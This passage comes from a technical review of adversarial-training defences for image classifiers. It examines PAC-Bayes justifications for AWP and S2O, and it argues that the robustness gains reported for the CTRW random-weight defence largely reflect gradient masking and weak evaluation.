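No independent group appears to have retrained a network with the method. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) includes it in a comparison of defences on WideResNet-34-10, but marks its figures as copied from the original paper. The comparison does include a new run of TRADES, which scored 51.75% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Jin and colleagues measured 53.0% for TRADES in 2023 and reported 52.7% in 2026. These three results span 1.25 points, about as much as the gain from Randomized Adversarial Training. Differences in code and settings between groups probably explain much of this spread, and they would not affect a comparison within one group. A gain of this size is therefore weak evidence unless one group trained both networks in the same way.

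The 2026 paper also gives a reason to doubt that noise in the attack is necessary. Its method, S2O, penalises statistical relations between weights and crafts its training attacks with ordinary PGD. On the same network, it raised TRADES from 52.7% to 54.1% under AutoAttack, almost matching the 54.2% for Randomized Adversarial Training. Randomized Adversarial Training does better when each method is combined with AWP, scoring 57.4%, while S2O scores 55.9%, slightly below AWP alone. The paper repeats the 2023 result for Randomized Adversarial Training with TRADES rather than measuring the method again.

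## Generalisation bounds for random weights and the S2O method

S2O comes from a theorem about networks with random weights, but it adds no noise to any weight. Under AutoAttack, it almost matches Randomized Adversarial Training. The theorem is a PAC-Bayes bound, a guarantee that limits how much worse a randomised classifier can do on new data than on its training data. Wu and colleagues cited a simpler PAC-Bayes bound to explain why Adversarial Weight Perturbation (AWP) works. That bound supports random noise at least as directly as it supports AWP's worst-case changes, but AWP did much better than random noise in their experiments.

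### The bound and its three parts

A PAC-Bayes bound compares two probability distributions over the weights. The first, called the prior, must be chosen without using the training data and is usually a Gaussian centred on zero with standard deviation σ. The second is a Gaussian with the same standard deviation centred on the trained weights θ, so sampling from it means adding noise ν to θ. The farther θ is from zero, in units of σ, the more the weights may have adapted to the training images, and the weaker the guarantee.

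In *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) wrote the bound for ordinary error as a sum of three parts. Wu and colleagues replaced ordinary error with error under attack. This is valid because the theorem holds for any loss between 0 and 1 that depends on one image and one set of weights. Error under attack is such a loss, since it is 1 if some permitted change to the image fools the network and 0 otherwise.

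Let $\hat\rho(\theta)$ be the share of the $n$ training images on which some permitted change fools the network, and $\rho(\theta)$ the same share among all possible images. (Here ρ counts errors, whereas earlier it measured the loss.) Then, with probability at least $1-p$ over the choice of training images,

$$\mathbb{E}_\nu[\rho(\theta+\nu)] \;\le\; \hat\rho(\theta) \;+\; \Big(\mathbb{E}_\nu[\hat\rho(\theta+\nu)]-\hat\rho(\theta)\Big) \;+\; 4\sqrt{\frac1n\Big(\frac{\|\theta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}+\ln\frac{2n}{p}\Big)}$$

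The first part is the noise-free network's training error under attack. The second part is the average rise in that error when noise disturbs the weights. If attacks fool the trained network on 40% of training images and its noisy copies on 43% on average, the second part is three percentage points. Neyshabur and colleagues call this part expected sharpness, the average version of flatness, measured in errors. The third part is a complexity term, which grows with the size of the weights relative to the noise and shrinks with more training images.

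More noise raises the second part of the bound and lowers the third, so a flat loss guarantees little unless the weights are also small relative to the noise.

The middle part of the bound contains $\mathbb{E}_\nu[\hat\rho(\theta+\nu)]$. Training lowers this term when the attack step and the update step use the same draw of the noise, so the bound supports this kind of noisy training. It gives no reason to add noise to the attack alone, because none of its terms measures the error at θ under an attack crafted on θ+ν.

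### Replacing the average with a maximum

Wu and colleagues first made the third part constant by scaling the noise with the weights. If $\sigma = a\|\theta\|$, then $\|\theta\|^2/2\sigma^2 = 1/(2a^2)$. Strictly, the prior cannot depend on the trained weights. The usual fix is to prove the bound for a grid of noise levels chosen in advance, which makes it slightly looser.

That leaves the middle part to control. An average cannot exceed a maximum, so

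$$\mathbb{E}_\nu[\hat\rho(\theta+\nu)] \;\le\; \max_{v}\,\hat\rho(\theta+v)$$

and AWP lowers the right-hand side. Wu and colleagues concluded that this "theoretically justifies why AWP works". But the bound already holds with the average, and training with random noise would lower that average directly. Switching to the maximum only loosens the bound, possibly by a great deal. In the earlier example of a layer with one steep direction, the worst-case rise in loss was 36,864 times the average one.

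The inequality also requires the maximum to cover the region where the noise falls. In a space with millions of dimensions, nearly all Gaussian draws have about the same length. AWP searches only for changes of up to about 0.5% of the size of the weights, so its maximum can stand in for the average only if the noise is no larger than that. For a ResNet-18, with about 11 million weights and 50,000 training images, the third part would then be

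$$4\sqrt{\frac{11{,}000{,}000}{2\times0.005^2\times 50{,}000}} \approx 8{,}400$$

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this guarantees nothing. To bring the third part below 1, the noise would have to be about 42 times the size of the weights, and no trained network would still work with that much noise.

Other researchers have also questioned the link. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization*, describe AWP's maximum as "only loosely connected to the bound". Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, point out that the bound concerns Gaussian directions. They analyse worst-case weight changes with a different technique, but without attacks on the inputs. Neyshabur and colleagues had recommended using the average rather than the maximum.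 In their experiments, small networks trained on random labels had lower worst-case sharpness than those trained on true labels, even though a network cannot generalise from random labels.

The bound doesn't explain why AWP beat random noise, either. When Wu and colleagues added random noise to a trained network, its adversarial loss rose noticeably only once the noise was about as large as the weights, so the middle part of the bound was already close to zero at smaller noise levels. Yet after 200 epochs of standard adversarial training, a ResNet-18 had 84% robust accuracy on training images and 43% on test images. The third part of the bound therefore has to account for almost all of that 41-point gap, and neither AWP nor random noise is designed to reduce that part.

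### Minimising the bound directly

Wang and colleagues used a version of the bound without the square root, which is easier to minimise. If every weight has its own independent Gaussian, the best achievable value is approximately, up to a constant,

$$\min_\theta\;\Big[\hat\rho(\theta) + \frac{\|\theta\|^2}{2b\,\sigma_0^2} + \frac{\sigma_0^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla^2\hat\rho(\theta)\Big]$$

Here ρ̂ is again the adversarial training loss, $\sigma_0$ is the spread of the prior, and $b$ is a constant usually chosen in proportion to the number of training images. The second term is ordinary weight decay. The third is the curvature penalty that small Gaussian noise produces when the attack and the update use the same noise sample. Minimising the bound therefore leads to averaging the loss over random weight noise, without any worst-case weight change.

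Wang and colleagues computed the penalty without sampling noise, and only for the top layer, where it equals the squared length of the features entering the layer times $\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)$, where $p_j$ is the probability the network gives to class $j$. On ImageNet, they reported 48.9% robust accuracy with vision transformers, 2.7 points above their best baseline. The result is encouraging for curvature penalties, but it does not test random noise, and a penalty on one layer is only a rough proxy for the bound.

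### The network without noise

The original bound applies to the average error of a network whose weights are drawn at random. It does not cover the network that AWP and most other methods deploy, which uses the trained weights without noise and could do worse on new images than its noisy copies.

*Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (Yi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way around this for ordinary error. The bound for the noise-free network counts a training image as an error unless the correct label's score exceeds every other score by a margin τ. It also requires the noise to be small enough that, with probability at least 1/2, no output changes by τ/4 or more on any possible input. The noise is used only in the proof, and the guarantee applies to the fixed network.

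The drawback is a much larger complexity term. In the standard proof, the permitted noise level $\sigma$ is inversely proportional to the product of the layers' spectral norms, where a layer's spectral norm is the most it can stretch any input. If each of 18 layers can at most double the length of its input, the product is $2^{18}$, or about 262,000. The complexity term contains $1/\sigma^2$, so it includes the square of this product, roughly 70 billion. Such bounds can help in choosing what to penalise, but they are usually far too loose to certify a deep network.

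PAC-Bayes methods do better when the aim is to study the random predictor itself. *Non-vacuous generalization bounds for adversarial risk in stochastic neural networks* (Mustafa et al., 2024, cited in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, 2025) addresses networks that stay random. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) derives bounds on both ordinary and adversarial loss for a much simpler model. In its experiments, the bounds followed the measured behaviour, and building the attack into the distribution over weights consistently improved robustness.

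All the adversarial versions of the bound also use the training error under a perfect attack, whereas PGD finds only approximate maxima. Substituting the error measured under PGD can make the bound too low.

### Correlated weights in S2O

S2O stands for second-order statistics optimisation. In *Enhancing Adversarial Training with Second-Order Statistics of Weights* (2022), Jin, Yi and colleagues argued that the independent weight noise assumed in earlier bounds is unrealistic for neural networks. They allowed noise to be correlated within a layer but kept it independent between layers.

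Their first bound extended one by Farnia and colleagues that contained an extra factor for each type of attack, and this factor could be very large. In the extended version of March 2026, Jin and colleagues replaced it with a tighter bound based on work by Xiao and colleagues. For a noise-free network with $K$ layers, it has the form

$$\rho(\theta)\le\hat\rho_\tau(\theta)+O\left(\sqrt{\frac{(B+\epsilon)^2c^2\,\Phi(\theta)\,S(R)^2-\sum_l\ln\det R_l+\ln(Kn/p)}{\tau^2 n}}\right)$$

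The first term, $\hat\rho_\tau$, is the training error under attack with margin τ. $B$ is the largest possible length of an image vector, $c$ depends on the size of the network, and Φ combines the spectral norms with the overall size of the weights. $R_l$ is the correlation matrix of the noise in layer $l$, and $S(R)$ measures how strongly the noise is correlated across the rows and columns of each layer's weight matrix. The theorem limits the overall length of the change to the image, whereas most of the experiments limit the change to each colour value.

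The bound falls when the spectral norms in $S(R)$ fall and when the determinants rise. For two weights with correlation $r$, the correlation matrix has spectral norm $1+|r|$ and determinant $1-r^2$, so reducing $r$ from 0.6 to 0.2 lowers the spectral norm from 1.6 to 1.2 and raises the determinant from 0.64 to 0.96.

Both features are at their best when all correlations are zero, and the bound then reduces to the one by Xiao and colleagues. This is a serious problem for the argument behind S2O, because the noise is a device in the proof and, as Jin and colleagues noted in 2022, the underlying inequality holds for any noise distribution. One can therefore choose independent noise for any trained network and obtain the lowest value this formula allows. Training the network to have less correlated weights does not improve that guarantee.

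Jin and colleagues instead treat $R$ as a property of the trained network, which they estimate from the curvature of its loss. This is a reasonable way to motivate a penalty, but it adds an assumption. Yi and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the S2O paper, choose the noise covariance freely and optimise it for the given network. Their bound accounts for how strongly the outputs respond to each weight change, so unequal or correlated noise can make it tighter.

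### The penalty and how S2O estimates it

Computing spectral norms and determinants at every update would take too long, so S2O instead penalises the sum of the squared entries of the correlation matrix. In the two-weight example, this sum is $2+2r^2$, which also falls as the correlation weakens. Jin and colleagues proved that reducing the sum moves the spectral norm and determinant in the right direction when all the correlations in a matrix are equal. For unequal correlations, they relied on simulations with 10,000 random 9×9 matrices.

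Training gives each weight only one value, so S2O cannot compute the correlations between weights directly. It estimates them with the Laplace approximation, which treats the trained weights as the peak of a Gaussian whose covariance is the inverse of the loss's curvature matrix. As in Adv-BNN, the spread is wider where the loss curves more gently. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the curvature matrix has $10^{12}$ entries, so Jin and colleagues approximate it as the Kronecker product of two 1,000×1,000 matrices. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the loss curves with the layer's outputs.

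They keep only the inverse of the first matrix and rescale it so that every diagonal entry is 1. Calling the result $M$ for clean images and $M'$ for attacked ones, S2O adds

$$\alpha\big(\|M\|_F^2+\|M'\|_F^2\big)$$

to the usual loss, where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries and α sets the strength. To save time, the experiments use the last layer alone. Wang and colleagues describe the matrix as computed from the network's class scores, which would make it just 10×10 on CIFAR-10.

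By this stage, little of the random-weight theory remains. The penalty discourages redundancy among a small set of values that the network computes for each image. Neither the penalty nor the attack step contains noise, and the attack is ordinary ten-step PGD on the current weights. Jin and colleagues sampled noisy weights only after training, to check the estimated correlations. In the classification by where noise enters, S2O therefore belongs in the row for standard training, with an added penalty.

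### Results in the 2026 version

The table gives accuracy in percent. AR-AT is a method for balancing clean and robust accuracy. "Synthetic data" means training used a million generated images. ViT-B and DeiT-S are vision transformers. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs, and Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset and network | Baseline | Clean | Clean, S2O | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, S2O |
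|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Standard | 82.41 | 83.65 | 47.1 | 48.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | TRADES | 82.89 | 84.15 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | TRADES with AWP | 82.30 | 83.79 | 51.7 | 52.4 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES | 83.98 | 85.67 | 52.7 | 54.1 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES with AWP | 84.99 | 86.01 | 56.2 | 55.9 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | AR-AT | 90.89 | 90.45 | 50.77 | 53.16 |
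| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES | 60.38 | 63.40 | 26.9 | 27.6 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES with AWP | 60.27 | 64.17 | 28.5 | 29.9 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | AR-AT | 72.51 | 72.36 | 24.18 | 27.09 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | Synthetic data | 88.61 | 88.93 | 61.0 | 61.4 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | Synthetic data | 63.66 | 63.77 | 31.0 | 31.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WideResNet-28-10 | Synthetic data | 65.19 | 65.28 | 31.3 | 31.6 |
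| CIFAR-10, ViT-B | Standard | 85.53 | 85.66 | 48.33 | 48.97 |
| CIFAR-10, DeiT-S | Standard | 84.13 | 84.42 | 47.26 | 48.36 |
| Imagenette, ViT-B | Standard | 91.40 | 91.40 | 64.20 | 66.40 |
| Imagenette, DeiT-S | Standard | 90.40 | 91.00 | 60.20 | 63.60 |

S2O improves robust accuracy in all but one row of the table, and usually improves clean accuracy too. With standard training, TRADES and AWP, the gains under AutoAttack are mostly between 0.7 and 1.4 points. These results date from 2022 and are unchanged in the new version.

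The larger gains are less certain. For AR-AT, Jin and colleagues describe training only the combined version, so differences in code or settings may account for some of the two-to-three-point gain. The Imagenette figures are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests a test set of 500 images. If so, the gains of 2.2 and 3.4 points amount to 11 and 17 images, and the sampling error for each network is about two points.

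The gains with synthetic data are at most 0.4 points. Jin and colleagues obtained them by training existing networks for five more epochs with S2O, and they report no control trained for the extra epochs without S2O.

The 2022 version also combined S2O with AVMixup, which trains on blends of clean and attacked images. Adding S2O raised accuracy from 59.75% to 60.43% under 20-step PGD but lowered it from 39.7% to 39.3% under AutoAttack, so it did not correct AVMixup's inflated robustness under PGD. A 2026 test with BPDA, an attack designed for defences that block gradients, adds little evidence because the attack was much weaker than ordinary PGD. Standard adversarial training kept 75.62% accuracy under BPDA, compared with 52.77% under PGD.

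S2O raised the training time of a ResNet-18 from 309 to 368 seconds per epoch, a 19% increase. Applying the penalty only to attacked images cut this to 340 seconds. Accuracy under PGD hardly changed, going from 55.11% to 55.02%, but clean accuracy fell from 83.65% to 82.89%, which erased most of S2O's gain on clean images.

### Whether the theory accounts for the gain

Jin and colleagues checked that S2O changes the statistics it targets. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, S2O gave lower spectral norms and a higher determinant than standard training, whether measured by the Laplace estimate or from sampled weights. They sampled weights by adding noise to the trained network and training it for another 50 epochs at a very low learning rate, keeping only weights whose loss stayed within 0.05 of the original. This confirms that the penalty reduces the estimated correlations, but not that the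 reduction causes the gain in robustness.

Their experiment with the penalty strength α, again on a ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, comes closest to testing the theory. The gap is the difference between training and test accuracy under 20-step PGD, in percentage points.

| α | Training, PGD (%) | Test, PGD (%) | Gap | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.33 | 52.77 | 9.56 | 47.1 |
| 0.05 | 61.99 | 53.82 | 8.17 | 48.5 |
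| 0.1 | 61.50 | 55.11 | 6.39 | 48.3 |
| 0.2 | 60.27 | 54.59 | 5.68 | 47.8 |
| 0.3 | 59.36 | 54.24 | 5.12 | 46.5 |
| 0.4 | 58.41 | 52.92 | 5.49 | 46.7 |

The gap shrinks steadily as α rises to 0.3, as expected if the penalty improved generalisation. But AutoAttack accuracy peaks at the weakest setting and falls below the baseline at 0.3, where the gap is smallest. Many penalties that make training data harder to fit would also narrow the gap, so the pattern is not specific to weight correlations.

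Neither version of the paper reports an ablation that separates the theory's contribution from the general benefit of regularisation. Jin and colleagues did not calculate the bound for their trained networks to see whether it predicts which are most robust. They also did not compare S2O with a plain penalty on correlated features, which would show whether the Laplace estimate matters. They kept the same penalty when they replaced the 2022 bound with the 2026 one, so the experiments are not evidence for one bound over the other.

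## Random weights kept at test time: the CTRW defence

S2O uses no noise at any stage, whereas Constrained Trainable Random Weight (CTRW) keeps some weights random during both training and test time. In *Adversarial Robustness through Random Weight Sampling*, Ma, Dong and Xu (2023) reported that CTRW raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 25.87 points on a ResNet-18 and by 21.99 points on a 34-layer WideResNet. Much of that gain probably comes from a weak test, because the attack crafts each image using one draw of the random weights and the network then classifies it using another.

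### Random factors in front of a layer

CTRW leaves the ordinary weights of the network alone and adds a small set of random ones. These multiply the values $x$ that enter a chosen layer, one random weight per value:

$$x \;\rightarrow\; x\odot W, \qquad W_i = \mu_i + \sigma_i z_i, \qquad z_i\sim\mathcal N(0,1)$$

Gradient descent learns each mean $\mu_i$ and spread $\sigma_i$, as in Adv-BNN. If a weight has mean 0.9 and spread 0.6, an incoming value of 0.5 might become 0.60 on one pass and 0.25 on the next.

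Ma and colleagues tried placing the random weights at several positions in a ResNet-18 and got the best results at the first convolutional layer. The exact position within that layer also mattered a good deal. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent.

| Where the random weights act | Clean | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (adversarial training only) | 81.84 | 52.16 |
| Layer input | 83.69 | 69.27 |
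| Layer output | 78.06 | 59.14 |
| Input and output | 72.69 | 49.52 |
| Filters | 68.11 | 55.34 |

The input to the first layer is the image itself. The learned spreads average about 0.667 and sum to about 2,048, which fits 3,072 random weights, one for each colour value in a CIFAR-10 image. So in its best form, CTRW appears to rescale the image at random before it enters the network. Randomising the filters, which is closer to what Adv-BNN and PNI do, raised accuracy under PGD by only 3 points and lowered clean accuracy by almost 14 points.

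### The limits on the spread

Training without a limit on the spreads shrank most of them towards zero, which removed most of the noise. Accuracy under PGD was 54.59%, only 2.4 points above plain adversarial training. Ma and colleagues therefore set a lower limit on the sum of the spreads. After each update, the algorithm raises the spreads if their sum is below this limit.

The lower limit is meant to make an attacker's gradients unreliable. Because the random weights simply multiply the layer's input, the gradient passing back through them is multiplied by the same weights. If the rest of the network responds alike on both draws, the gradients from two draws are about as similar as the draws themselves. Ma and colleagues measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights and want it below a small threshold. Their lemma states that this happens with probability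 at least $\Phi(\alpha)$, for a chosen negative number α, if

$$\sum_i\sigma_i \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon' - \sum_i\mu_i}{\alpha\sum_i|W_i|}$$

where $W$ is the draw the attacker used and $\epsilon'$ is close to zero. The experiments set the size of α to 0.001, and Ma and colleagues simplify the right-hand side to $1/|\alpha| = 1{,}000$.

The lemma does not hold in general. Take 100 random weights with mean 1 and spread 0.5, and suppose the attacker's draw happens to be 1 everywhere. With $\alpha=-0.02$, the lemma requires the spreads to add up to at least 50, which they do, so the cosine should be near or below zero at least 49% of the time. But the dot product of the two draws has mean 100 and standard deviation $0.5\sqrt{100}=5$, so it would have to fall 20 standard deviations below its mean to reach zero, which practically never happens. The proof mistakenly uses the product of two sums in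 place of the standard deviation, which is far smaller. The experimental results are also below the lemma's lower bound, which is 49.96% for $\alpha=-0.001$. Ma and colleagues measured 45.58% on CIFAR-10 and 41.24% on CIFAR-100.

An upper limit on the noise is meant to protect clean accuracy, since too much noise makes the network's answers erratic. The lemma gives a minimum probability that the output on one draw of the weights is less than the output on another draw plus a small margin. With the published setting, that minimum is 50.3%. This guarantees almost nothing, because two draws from the same distribution are interchangeable, so the first output is no higher than the second at least half the time, however large the noise. The published algorithm enforces only the lower limit.

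The limits are still useful as settings found by experiment. Raising the sum of the spreads from 1 to 1,024 increased accuracy under PGD from 54.59% to 67.72% and clean accuracy from 83.64% to 85.05%. Both fell above the estimated upper limit of about 2,400. Learning the individual spreads added little by comparison, giving 69.48% against 67.75% when they were fixed at the lower limit.

### One draw for the attack, another for the update

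For each batch, CTRW training computes a ten-step PGD attack against a single draw of the random weights. It then makes a new, independent draw and updates the network on the attacked images. CTRW also keeps the weights random at test time.

Unlike Adv-BNN, CTRW uses one draw of the random weights for every attack step, so its training attack fits only that draw. Independent draws weakened the attack in the linear example with three weights, and CTRW's noise is large enough for this effect to matter.

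Ma and colleagues call this black-box training, because the network learns from images computed against a different copy of itself. Their test likewise has the attacker draw the random weights once and run every attack step against them, after which the network classifies the resulting image with a new draw. CTRW therefore trains against the same kind of attack that the test uses to measure its robustness. The *PubDef* network, which was defenceless against attacks on its own weights, had a more extreme version of this problem.

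### The AutoAttack results

The baseline in this table is adversarial training without random weights. All figures are percentages except the gain, which is in points.

| Dataset and network | Clean, baseline | Clean, CTRW | AutoAttack, baseline | AutoAttack, CTRW | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 81.84 | 83.69 | 47.69 | 73.56 | 25.87 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 85.27 | 85.87 | 52.24 | 74.23 | 21.99 |
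| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.81 | 56.63 | 24.48 | 45.58 | 21.10 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 60.11 | 60.62 | 28.36 | 50.47 | 22.11 |

Methods that remove the noise before testing gain far less. On a WideResNet-34-10, Randomized Adversarial Training added 1.2 points to TRADES, and AWP, which uses no random noise, added 3.1. Taken at face value, CTRW's 74.23% would also beat the RobustBench leader, even though CTRW uses a much smaller network and only the 50,000 ordinary training images.

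Random weights do not protect the network without adversarial training. In *Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness through Random Sampling under Constraints* (2023), Ma and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with CTRW on clean images only, and its accuracy under 20-step PGD was 3.44%. The supplement also compares CTRW with PNI, Adv-BNN and Learn2Perturb on four small networks. However, six of the entries for Adv-BNN and Learn2Perturb are all 54.62%, which looks like a copying error.

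### Stronger attacks that do less damage

The results for individual attacks are the best evidence that something is wrong with the test. They are percentages for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. "Free spread" is the version of CTRW without limits, in which most of the noise disappeared.

| Attack | Baseline | CTRW, free spread | CTRW |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 56.70 | 58.93 | 66.49 |
| Five steps with momentum | 54.96 | 57.02 | 65.47 |
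| 20-step PGD | 52.16 | 54.59 | 69.48 |
| AutoAttack | 47.69 | 54.99 | 73.56 |
| DeepFool | 0.35 | 78.39 | 82.45 |

The baseline's accuracy falls from each of the first four attacks to the next, as it should. CTRW's accuracy falls more under a single-step attack than under a 20-step attack, and less under AutoAttack than under either. Athalye and colleagues list a one-step attack beating a many-step attack as a symptom of gradient masking. An attacker can choose whichever attack works best, so these tests show that the ResNet-18's robust accuracy is at most 65.47%, eight points below the headline figure.

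On ImageNet, too, CTRW did slightly better against 50 steps of PGD (60.16%) than against 10 (59.29%).

AutoAttack probably does poorly because it stops working on an image once one of its attacks has fooled the network. One of these attacks, FAB, looks for the smallest change that fools the network. An image that only just fools one draw of the weights often fails to fool the next. DeepFool also stops near the point where the label changes, and its column shows that a little noise can defeat such an attack. The free-spread network gained 2.4 points under PGD but 78 under DeepFool. Zhou and colleagues had seen the same effect when adding noise to networks that were already trained.

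Running PGD for longer does not help the attacker, because every step uses the same draw of weights. In Ma and colleagues' tests, accuracy under PGD stayed within one percentage point of 69% from just over 10 steps to 100. They presented this as a sign of stability, but we would expect the same result from an attack that had fully adapted to the wrong draw.

### A partial test with redrawn noise

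The supplement includes an experiment that Ma and colleagues call an expectation-over-transformation test. They trained a new ResNet-18 with CTRW and let PGD redraw the random weights at every step. Robust accuracy was 13.4 points lower than in the original test, and CTRW's lead over the baseline was 6.8 points. These two figures don't quite agree, because subtracting 13.4 from the published 69.48% gives 56.1%, while adding 6.8 to the baseline's 52.16% gives 59.0%. By either figure, redrawing the weights removed more than half of CTRW's 17.3-point lead under PGD.

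Ma and colleagues suggest that redrawing the weights brings the attack's gradients closer to those at prediction time, which means the attack improved. They treat the result as a side effect of frequent sampling, but the lower figure is the better estimate of robustness, as with Adv-BNN.

Even this attack used only one gradient per step, and Adv-BNN and PNI had lost their leads in retests that averaged several. Neither the CTRW paper nor its supplement reports a result with such averaging, and no later study appears to have published one. It is therefore unclear whether the remaining lead of four to seven points would survive such a test. The abstract of a master's thesis, *On Adversarial Defense of Constrained Trainable Random Weight Sampling* (Ma, 2024), repeats the gains of 22 to 25 points under AutoAttack.

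The supplement's gradient-free attacks are inconclusive. CTRW kept 77.73% accuracy under Square Attack, compared with 54.68% for the baseline, but the noise disrupts gradient-free attacks too, as it does with PNI. An attacker can counter this by querying the network several times and averaging the outputs. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) tested this on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, with up to ten queries per attack step. The attack's success rate reached almost 80% against one earlier randomised defence and 70% against two others.

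### Randomised ensembles and the limits of AutoAttack

A randomised ensemble contains several complete networks and picks one at random for each prediction. This is a cruder form of randomisation than CTRW, which in effect picks from an unlimited number of similar networks. Two studies of such ensembles found that high scores under standard attacks were weak evidence of robustness.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, examined two-network ensembles that had seemed about 15 points more robust than a single adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. Under an attack designed for ensembles, they were less robust than the single network on all five network designs tested. The earlier evaluation had already used PGD on the exact average loss, so the error did not come from sampling too few draws. PGD on an average loss can settle on a change to the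 input that fools neither network, even when another change would fool one of them. A test of CTRW should therefore at least average gradients over weight draws, but surviving that test would not prove the defence sound.

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, 2024) deliberately built ensembles that appear more robust under AutoAttack than they are. Ensembles containing ordinary networks had near-record AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but almost no accuracy under attacks adapted to them. The CIFAR-10 ensemble containing an adversarially trained network scored 90.8% under AutoAttack and 18.2% under the adapted attack.

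Boytsov and colleagues also describe how easy this mistake is to make. When AutoAttack detects randomness, it prints a warning that is easy to miss, recommends its randomised version, and continues running. The randomised version averages gradients, but it consists only of gradient attacks and can fail on networks with masked gradients. The standard version also includes the gradient-free Square Attack, but in their experiments simple randomisation defeated attacks of this kind.

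*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found a similar gap in a different defence that relies heavily on randomness. The defence's CIFAR-10 accuracy was 61.8% under AutoAttack but about 11% under an attack that averaged 100 gradients per step and bypassed a component that masked gradients. The retest used only 100 images, but sampling error cannot explain a 50-point difference.

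### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

CTRW has since become a standard baseline for new randomised defences. Dhar, Xia and colleagues tested it on four medical image datasets, with changes of at most 8/255, in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026). The figures are percentages.

| Images | Clean, adversarial training | Clean, CTRW | AutoAttack, adversarial training | AutoAttack, CTRW |
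|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 89.1 | 88.4 | 74.2 | 84.5 |
| Tissue slides | 92.2 | 90.4 | 76.3 | 86.7 |
| Skin lesions | 75.2 | 74.3 | 54.2 | 63.3 |
| Retinas | 78.2 | 76.4 | 58.3 | 69.7 |

CTRW's gains of 9 to 11 points are less than half its gains on CIFAR-10, and this time AutoAttack did at least as much damage as PGD. But the attacks listed are PGD, its self-adjusting version and AutoAttack, with no mention of averaging over CTRW's noise. Dhar and colleagues themselves write that attacks that average over the noise have often defeated such defences.

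Dhar and colleagues' own defence, HyCAS, also redraws noise at test time and beats CTRW by 1.5 to 2.5 points in the same AutoAttack tests. It comes with a certificate, a proof that no change below a certain overall size can alter the network's average prediction. If valid, the certificate would remove any worry about weak attacks. The proof relies on the claim that the whole network at most doubles the distance between two inputs. They derive that limit for a single block and extend it to a stack of blocks, but two blocks that each double a distance can together quadruple it. The certified accuracy of 44.3% on CIFAR-10, for changes of overall length up to 0.75, therefore needs a firmer argument.

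Later papers continue this work on random networks. *Adversarial Robustness via Deformable Convolution with Stochasticity* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) randomises the positions from which a convolution reads its inputs, rather than randomising its weights, and again analyses how similar the gradients are between draws. *Does a Hybrid Space-Aware Randomized Defense Improve Empirical and Certified Adversarial Robustness?* (2026) combines random weights with random noise on the network's features, in both training and use.

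*DRIFT* (2026) proposes that many earlier defences that transform the image at random failed because the gradients stay aligned from one draw to the next, so an attack averaged over draws still works. Its remedy is to make the gradients diverge, which is also the purpose of CTRW's lower limit. However, Dbouk and Shanbhag warn that training for dissimilar gradients can exploit the weakness of PGD on the average loss and make an ensemble look more robust than it is.

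The most careful recent evaluation is of a network with random starting states instead of random weights. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports that this network, which had no adversarial training, kept 76.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the randomised version of AutoAttack, with gradients averaged over 20 draws per step. PGD with 100 steps left 76.10%, but PGD images computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 and transferred to the network left only 70.59%. An attack that did not use the network's gradients was thus stronger than one that averaged them, which is another symptom that Athalye and colleagues list. The paper therefore does not treat 76.63% as the worst case and notes that stronger adapted attacks could lower it. Nobody has reported a comparable set of tests for CTRW.
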